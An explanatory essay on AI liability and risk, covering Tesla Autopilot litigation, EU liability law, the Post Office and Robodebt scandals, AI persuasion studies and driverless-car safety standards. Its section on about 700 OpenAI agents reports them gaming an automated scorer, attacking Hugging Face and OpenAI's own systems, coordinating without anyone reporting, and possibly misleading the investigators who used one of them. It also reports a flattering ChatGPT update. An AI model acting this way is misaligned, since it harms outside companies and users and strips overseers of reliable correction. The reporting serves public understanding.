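The business groups have a point, because a company pays for the crashes its product causes but nobody directly pays it for the crashes its product prevents. Higher sales or cheaper insurance may reward it only partly. But a company also avoids paying for much of the harm it does cause. If victims recover their losses in only a share *s* of cases, a court that wants the company to bear the full cost of its harms would have to multiply the damages in those cases by

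$$\frac{1}{s}$$

The total award against Tesla is about 5.7 times the compensation, which would be the right multiple if victims recovered their losses in about one case in six. If only 1.53% of victims recovered anything, as the Harvard figures suggest for negligent injuries in hospitals, the multiple would have to be about 65. Nobody knows the share for Autopilot crashes, and Florida juries don't calculate punitive damages this way. But the comparison shows why a large award isn't necessarily excessive and why doctors' liability may deter very little.

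### Who holds the records?

The Benavides case also shows that a machine's records can be useful but hard to get. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla said for years that it didn't have the data. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the car's copy within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the record.

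The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him. A human driver could hardly have established from memory what he saw in those two seconds.

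The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. When a manufacturer controls the only good evidence, a victim may need a court order to get an explanation the manufacturer has had from the start.

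### What European law changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for injured people to get evidence and compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products first sold or used after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

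If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

Under the directive, another person's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and a company can't escape this liability through its terms of service. If the directive applied to a case like Benavides, Tesla could owe the victims all of their compensation instead of 33%, and would then have to seek a contribution from the driver. However, European courts usually award much smaller sums than American juries.

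A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that reflects Matthias's point about prediction. But if the company still controls the product, for example through updates, that includes knowledge it could have used after the sale. Countries can drop the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law. Germany followed on 27 October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order evidence from suppliers and regulators too.

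The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. A good applicant rejected by three firms using the same faulty program would normally get nothing under the directive either. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that companies can't claim at all, and that Britain's Law Commission has proposed similar rules for software.

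The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims sue over an AI company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules and a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. One disputed question is what should happen when a system does damage during testing, before its maker puts it on sale. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says recent incidents with AI agents have made this question more pressing.

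Italy has acted alone on AI liability. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to claim directly from the defendant's insurer. The decree also criminalises omitting required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system if this endangers lives. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone without having to prove that anyone foresaw the particular error.

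### Suits against chatbot makers

Companies have sometimes tried to use the responsibility gap as a defence. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger about refunds for a bereavement fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about C$800. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it, as it was for the rest of the site.

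Cases about suicide are much harder. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed product-liability claims to go ahead. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any jury had decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

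A settlement may compensate a family, but it sets no precedent and may leave the conversations and the company's internal records private. Even so, these families got more redress than most people harmed by bad personal advice. If a friend said something terrible to a suicidal teenager, there would probably be no written record, no insurance to cover it and very little money to recover.

### Traffic tickets for driverless cars

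Until recently, police in California had no ordinary way to ticket a driverless car. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said new rules would address this gap, according to the Miami Herald. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone.

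The memo mentions no fine like the one a person gets for running a red light, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV will investigate each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company can't fix the problem. For a company with thousands of cars, that is a much greater threat than a fine of a few hundred dollars. A threat to the whole fleet also makes sense when every car can share a fault, as Waymo's did with school buses. Whether it deters anything will depend on how often the DMV is willing to take cars off the road.

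### When people answer for a computer's errors

In the British Post Office scandal, people answered for a computer's errors. From 1999, the Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon was not AI, but its bugs sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office used its contracts with the people who ran the branches, called subpostmasters, to make them cover the shortfalls. Many called a helpline, where staff told them that nobody else was having the problem.

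Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people for theft, false accounting and similar crimes. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Each court looked at one case at a time, and in a single case a dishonest subpostmaster may have seemed more likely than a software fault. It was much less likely that hundreds of subpostmasters with clean records had all started stealing.

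In 2019, the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls. The 555 people who brought the case settled for £58 million, but legal costs left them only about £20,000 each. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024, and by the following year the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

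Horizon kept records, and a large state-owned organisation was answerable for it, yet most victims waited well over a decade for either an explanation or proper compensation. The bugs would have done far less damage if the Post Office had disclosed them. The same could happen with AI if a hospital or an employer trusts a system's output over the word of the person it accuses. Unlike the English presumption, which favoured the computer, the EU's presumption of a defect favours the injured person, but the directive would probably not have covered the subpostmasters' lost money or their convictions.

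### Which functions does AI weaken?

The clearest improvement AI offers is in compensation. Someone injured by a driverless taxi can claim from a large company instead of a driver with $25,000 of insurance. But this helps only if the company can pay for all its errors at once. Suppose 10,000 doctors, each with $1 million of insurance, each injure a patient who needs $1 million. Their insurers can pay everyone in full. If one company's software causes all 10,000 injuries and the company has $2 billion, it can pay only a fifth of the $10 billion its victims need. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring insurance in proportion to the number of people a system serves.

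Deterrence may improve too, even if victims sue no more often than they did in New York. If 1.53% of those 10,000 patients filed claims, 153 doctors would hear about their mistakes and the other 9,847 might never know. A company responsible for all 10,000 injuries would get the same 153 claims about one product. It would still pay for only a small part of the harm, but it would have a much better chance of finding the fault and could then correct it in every copy.

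An AI system's logs can support a better explanation of an error than a tired doctor's memory can, if the victim can get them, but they record what the system did and may not show why. Victims may also have to choose between an explanation and compensation. Angulo and the sister of Benavides told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had passed up "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done.

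Of these functions, AI weakens blame the most. Victims can blame a company's executives for releasing a system recklessly, but if the release was careful, they may find that nobody did wrong, or that only an operator like Vasquez did. This may matter little for everyday errors, since so few of the people who make them are blamed, and sometimes the wrong people are. It matters much more when an AI system does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

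## Does the reach of a single AI system make its failures different in kind?

Reach mostly just increases the number of failures. It changes the kind of failure when a fault also affects the people or systems that would normally notice and correct it. That did not fully happen when a ChatGPT update flattered its users in 2025, when an Australian welfare scheme unlawfully billed hundreds of thousands of people, or when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in 2026, though it came close to happening in the investigation of that attack.

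Reach is how many people, places and kinds of activity one decision-maker's fault can affect before somebody stops it. It has four parts that researchers can measure separately: the number of people exposed to the fault, the time until somebody notices and stops it, the range of activities it affects, and its influence on what people believe. If a fault affects *r* new people a day, goes unnoticed for $T_n$ days and takes another $T_s$ days to stop, the number of people affected is

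$$r\,(T_n + T_s)$$

A fault that affects a million people a day for three days reaches three million. So does one that affects 2,000 people a day for a little over four years.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the release began.

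ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some of them didn't use it on the days when it was giving flattering answers, but more than 100 million people may still have received one. The flattery probably did no harm to many of them, such as people who wanted a recipe, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

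OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the tests it did run missed the fault. During training, a model learns to give answers that score well on several measures. OpenAI had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main measure that had kept flattery in check. In an experiment before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

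OpenAI could compare users of the old version with users of the new one. The comparison failed because the new version's fault was flattery, which people often like, so it improved one of the results OpenAI was using to look for faults.

### Robodebt

Robodebt affected far fewer people on any given day, but it lasted more than four years. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used this automated system, which involved no modern AI, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The system compared benefit records with tax records, and for many people it spread their income evenly over the year, as Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax-policy blog, explains.

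Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Her average income over the year's 26 fortnights is A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging treats her as if she had earned that amount in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she earned nothing, so the government asks her to repay benefits she was entitled to. The calculation would be right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year often have uneven incomes.

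Federal judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. That is an average of about A$4,100 claimed per person and about A$2,000 collected from each person who paid. A minister's speech, the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*, puts the number of people slightly lower, at 416,000.

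Many people noticed the fault early. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued even though several oversight bodies looked into it and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases.

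The department also avoided a ruling that might have ended the scheme sooner. In March 2019, a government solicitor advised that Madeleine Masterton, who was challenging a A$40,000 debt in court, had a "very good" chance of winning. The department dropped her debt, so the court never ruled on whether the method was lawful, and the scheme ran for eight months after the advice (InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022)). As with the settlements by chatbot makers, everyone else had to wait for relief.

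The scheme's error reached so many people because of the policy as well as the software. One caseworker who misunderstood income in the same way could have wrongly billed only the people in her own files, but a faulty training manual could have given every caseworker the same misunderstanding. Automation made things worse by reducing human checks. A person who looked at the file might have seen that the woman in the example had no job when she claimed benefits.

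The government eventually cancelled the debts and agreed to repay the A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. The interest came to about A$290 for each person who had paid. Much of the financial loss was reversible, unlike most harm from medical errors, but the distress of being chased for a false debt was not.

### Seven hundred agents: one failure or many?

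In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on difficult cybersecurity problems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents.

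Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) describes their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

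The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. This delay left time for more failures. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters report that on 19 July agents hacked parts of OpenAI's own systems in two separate incidents.

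From Hugging Face's point of view, this was one attack. If we count agents instead, 700 of the 1,200 on the board failed, a rate of 58%. But that rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would attack a company on its own, because the agents faced similar problems, read each other's messages and joined the attack gradually. One agent's recorded reasoning included the words "We should obey collective". It tried to delay, but then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

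The 500 or so agents that didn't join show that agents built on the same few models don't always act alike. Messages between agents may have done as much as shared software to correlate their behaviour, as when looters in a crowd encourage each other.

Anyone trying to prevent another attack should count the causes of this one, which were few. Some of the agents' tasks may have been impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI had also failed to isolate the agents properly, and its monitoring missed early signs. Better isolation alone might have stopped all 700. It therefore makes sense to treat the attack as one failure by OpenAI that allowed many connected failures by its agents.

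A human conspiracy on this scale would be very hard to keep secret. If each of 700 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody would report it is

$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. The accounts by Forlini and by Satter and Seetharaman mention no agent that reported the others. If the tendency to stay silent is common to all copies of a model, adding more copies doesn't make a leak more likely, and one of the usual limits on large human conspiracies disappears.

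OpenAI found that its agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one involving a protein database and another involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation studies AI agents, told Reuters that this breadth made the cheating more worrying, as it would if a pupil cheated in every class instead of one.

### Can one system change what people believe?

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. They asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an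 AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had cash prizes to compete for, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared for hours. They still lost:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
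| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

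The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7p.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change a person's politics for long. Someone who talks to the same system every day might be affected more, but the experiments didn't test that.

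The number of conversations could matter much more than the skill of the persuader. Canvassers typically had about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. An AI system that had a million political conversations a day would reach that number about every 15 minutes, while the AI's effect per conversation in these experiments was only about twice the canvassers'. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive system still has to reach people through platforms that may block it, and that most people wouldn't spend 14 minutes discussing a policy unless they were paid.

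*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents used facts and evidence to persuade voters in the US, Canada and Poland. Studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to the listener makes AI much more persuasive.

For society as a whole, the direction of persuasion also matters. Suppose a system shifts the opinions of a million people by two points each. If the direction is random for each person, average opinion will typically move by only about 0.002 points, since

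$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.002$$

If everyone's opinion moves two points in the same direction, average opinion also moves two points. A model with the same values in every conversation could therefore have more influence than a million advisers who disagree with one another.

There is some evidence of such uniformity. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about moral and political issues. For 47 of them, Pourdavood had enough repeated answers to compare Claude with national averages from 90 countries. On 31 of the 47 (66%), Claude's answers fell outside the range of the national averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

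Even so, some people may hold the same views as Claude. If 80% of a country's people answer 10 and the rest answer 5, the national average is 9. A model that answers 10 is then above the average but agrees with four in five people. Averages rarely reach the end of a scale, though individual answers often do. Pourdavood also chose questions on which countries disagree most, so the result is weak evidence about values that most people share.

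But the end of the scale can't explain every difference. On a ten-point question about income equality, Claude averaged 2.0, while national averages ranged from 4.4 to 9.4. That gap is large, although many individuals may still answer 2.

More important for reach, Claude's answers hardly varied, and on 40 of the 47 questions it gave the same answer all five times. Pourdavood also turned the survey questions into requests for personal advice and added a short sentence saying which country the user was writing from. Claude's tone changed a little, but the values implied by its advice barely changed for any of the 12 countries tested. However, a short sentence about location is a weak test of whether Claude can adapt. Another copy of Claude scored all of the advice, but a human who scored a sample of 40 answers agreed with it closely.

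Pourdavood did not measure whether users adopted Claude's values. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did change opinions, but they were instructed to persuade, and a chatbot giving advice usually isn't. Neither study shows that uniform advice is slowly moving many people in one direction, though this is plausible and Anthropic acknowledges the risk in Claude's constitution.

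The influence can also come from a developer's choices rather than the model's own values. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain power by deciding which positions their models promote. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

### People who already have great reach

Some people and institutions already have this kind of reach. A head of state can start a war, a broadcaster can mislead millions of people in one evening, and a panel writing a clinical guideline can change the treatment of patients its members will never meet. Societies place extra checks on them. Heads of state in democracies face elections, courts and legislatures. Many countries license broadcasters and require them to be accurate. Guideline panel members usually have to declare payments from drug companies and say how strong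 their evidence is.

Drug makers are perhaps the closest comparison to AI companies, since both sell the same product to millions of people. A company must test a new drug on small groups before selling it and keep reporting side effects afterwards, whereas a doctor can suggest an odd home remedy to one patient without running a trial. The company has these duties because of its product's reach, so applying similar duties to an AI system with similar reach would not be a double standard, even if an ordinary adviser doesn't face them.

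The checks can fail. The government that ran Robodebt was subject to elections and courts throughout, and the Royal Commission published its 57 recommendations in July 2023, more than three years after the scheme ended. Drug testing is stricter, but about 20 million Americans had taken the painkiller Vioxx by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor could not tell which of her patients' heart attacks the drug had caused. A trial revealed the danger by comparing people who took Vioxx with people who took a placebo.

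### Is reach only a larger number?

By the parity argument, reach is only a difference of degree, because a million doctors who each mislead one patient do as much harm as one system that misleads a million. Reach also multiplies the benefits of a good system and makes repairs faster. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, much faster than anyone could retrain a million doctors.

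The argument on the other side is that some failures leave no unaffected group. People who escape a fault can help others notice it, because they provide a comparison, as the placebo group did with Vioxx. Suppose a faulty AI adviser raises the share of users who make some serious mistake from 1.0% to 1.2%. The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise *d*, at the usual 5% level of significance, is roughly

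$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the average of the two shares. Here *n* is about 43,500. If everyone used the faulty version, researchers would have only past records to compare with, and many other things might have changed in the meantime. But a company with 500 million users could keep 43,500 of them on an older version, which is fewer than one in 10,000. Complete exposure is therefore often a choice.

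Unaffected people also help with repairs. Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of the population, and repairs take longer as helpers become scarcer, so that the harm to each victim is proportional to $1/(1-f)$. Total harm is then proportional to

$$\frac{f}{1-f}$$

Suppose the harm from a failure is proportional to the number of people affected divided by the number unaffected, who can help with repairs. That ratio is 1 when half the population is affected and 99 when 99% are, so roughly doubling the number of victims makes the harm 99 times as great. Real repairs won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how a failure that affects more people can become different in kind when almost nobody is left to help.

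None of the three cases got near that point. Even if the flattering answers reached every ChatGPT user, that was only about 6% of the world's population, and those users could remember how the model had behaved the week before. The sudden change made the fault easy to notice. If the flattery had been there from the first day, or had grown slowly over a year, users would have had less to compare it with.

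Robodebt is a problem for both arguments. It affected less than 2% of Australians, and many of those unaffected identified the fault but lacked the power to stop it. An unaffected group is of little use if the organisation responsible can ignore it. The number of victims kept growing for about three years after the scheme came under heavy criticism, more because of how officials responded than because of how many people a computer could bill.

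Outsiders were also the first to notice the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigation that followed is better evidence for a difference in kind. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 agent transcripts, and reading them all by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones quotes them as saying that they noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

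If a dishonest model also checks the evidence of its own dishonesty, the fault affects the means of correcting it. Investigators can reduce this risk by using models from other companies, provided those models don't share the fault. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her judgement, and other experts may disagree. But a takeover that people could never reverse would clearly be different in kind from a million separate errors.

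A mistaken belief could also spread until few people question it, as the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts did without AI. An AI adviser could spread such a belief faster, and to people who had never read a baby book. For now, people can consult rival models, books and each other, but Claude's uniform answers would be much more dangerous if everyone got their advice from Claude.

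## How much safer than people should an AI system have to be?

An AI system that takes over a task should cause less harm than the people it replaces, by a margin too large to be luck. The public usually asks for much more, often a machine four or five times as safe as a person. Some of this extra demand is justified, but part of it is bias. A system that only checks a person's work can be worth having even if it makes more mistakes than the person.

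### One car, four yardsticks

A driverless car that had 1,500 crashes per 100 million miles, counting even the smallest bumps, would crash less often than the average human driver but more often than people do when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, gives the human rates, which come from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. The average driver had 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, most of them too minor for a police report. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up about 18.7% of all driving but only 12.3% of the crashes, so its crash rate was about two-thirds of the average, or 1,347 by Goodall's calculation.

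| Human yardstick | Crashes per 100 million miles | Is the car safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 2,020 | yes |
| Average driver with assistance that prevents 30% of crashes | 1,414 | no |
| Careful driver | 1,347 | no |
| Driver with a perfect record | 0 | no |

The 30% figure is made up, because the benefit depends on the technology. A perfect record is a poor standard, because a careful driver who covers 12,000 miles a year has about a 20% chance of going ten years without a crash. Goodall points out that a car that had to match the safest 1% of drivers might never be allowed to crash.

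The right baseline depends on what the car replaces, as it does for software that replaces radiologists. The car prevents about a quarter of crashes if it replaces a cross-section of drivers, but causes 11% more if it replaces only careful ones. It might also replace a bus. Between 2008 and 2017, 0.28 car occupants died per 100 million passenger-miles in the US, compared with 0.015 bus occupants. Even a car a third safer than average would therefore be about 12 times as deadly per mile for its passengers as a bus.

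The type of crash matters too. Leaving out drunk driving lowers Goodall's average only from 2,020 to 2,010, because most crashes are minor and people drive few miles drunk. But about three in ten US road deaths involve a drunk driver, so comparing an AI with sober drivers instead of all drivers raises the standard much more for deaths than for minor crashes.

In medicine, the hardest baseline for an AI system to beat can be a doctor who uses AI. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared programs that detect bleeding in the brain with radiologists who could see the programs' results. The programs alone missed 45 bleeds (4.09%) and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 (1.09%) and raised four. A hospital whose radiologists already have such software shouldn't replace them with it, even if the software would beat a radiologist working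 alone.

### What British law requires

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: driverless cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without the cars. A car can meet only one of these aims. The car with 1,500 crashes would make roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it isn't as safe as a careful driver. A car as safe as a careful driver could still make roads more dangerous if it mostly replaced buses or led people to travel much more.

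The Department for Transport published the draft principles on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The draft sets the minimum standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act allows.

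Some people wanted a higher standard. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter rule would delay the cars and their benefits. A stricter rule would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation, which uses the "competent and careful" standard and may take effect in early 2027.

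The draft contains no numerical target either. British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference in crashes, police data are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be just as safe. That is plausible, but a car could pass every test and still make a mistake no examiner anticipated, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The Act therefore also requires a yearly report on how the cars perform.

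"Careful and competent" is vague, as people in the department's workshops pointed out, but they liked the standard more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise definition, under which the driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That standard is closer to the best expert's than to an ordinary careful driver's.

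### Would waiting for safer cars cost lives?

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND estimated the cost of a strict standard. They compared a policy that allows driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The lives saved in a given year are roughly

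$$D \times s \times g$$

where *D* is the number of road deaths there would be without driverless cars, *s* is the share of miles those cars drive, and *g* is how much safer they are. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 200 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios:

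| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars reach about 90% safer | 2035 | by release |
| Cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in every scenario in the long run and in most scenarios in the short run. The dates are only illustrative, because nobody was selling such cars to consumers in 2020.

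The result depends heavily on assumptions about learning and uptake, which users of the model supply, according to RAND's documentation. In a rough version of the early scenario, with 40,000 deaths a year and steady growth in both uptake and safety, the cars save about 840,000 lives by 2070, but only about 57,000 before 2035. The first cars therefore matter mostly because they get buyers used to the technology and help it improve. If a company could make its cars 90% safer just as quickly with a small test fleet, and people then bought them faster, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

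A disaster could also reverse the conclusion. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose early release has a probability *p* of leading to a disaster that ends adoption for good before the cars have saved many lives, while late release has no such risk. Early release then saves more lives on average only if

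$$(1-p) \times 1{,}100{,}000 > 580{,}000$$

which means that *p* must be below about 47%. If the disaster delayed adoption by 20 years instead of ending it, early release would do roughly as well as waiting, apart from any extra deaths in the disaster itself. So the case for early release survives a moderate risk of backlash in this pair of scenarios, though the threshold would be lower if waiting cost fewer lives. (Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND said he had no influence on the report, which also went through peer review.)

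### How large a margin do people demand?

The RAND model's result depends on people accepting the early cars, and surveys suggest that many wouldn't. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people about traffic risks of different sizes. The respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China, according to Insurance Journal (2018). A random half answered about human drivers and the rest about self-driving cars. By Goodall's conversion, half of the respondents would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from self-driving cars, about a seventh as many. Liu and colleagues concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and would broadly accept ones that were about 100 times as safe.

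Respondents may have asked for too much because, as Goodall noticed, the survey gave them US crash and death rates that were only about a quarter of the official ones. Half of them also wanted human drivers to be far safer than they are. But in later studies in China and South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent again found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe, so the preference for a large margin doesn't depend on one survey in one city.

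*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first, with 1,745 people, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as the respondent did. In the second, with 896 people, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer self-driving car.

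The third study tested whether people demand so much of self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. Half of its 1,925 participants first read that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. This lowered their rating of their own safety from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less demanding of human drivers, but it had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars. On average across the whole study, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

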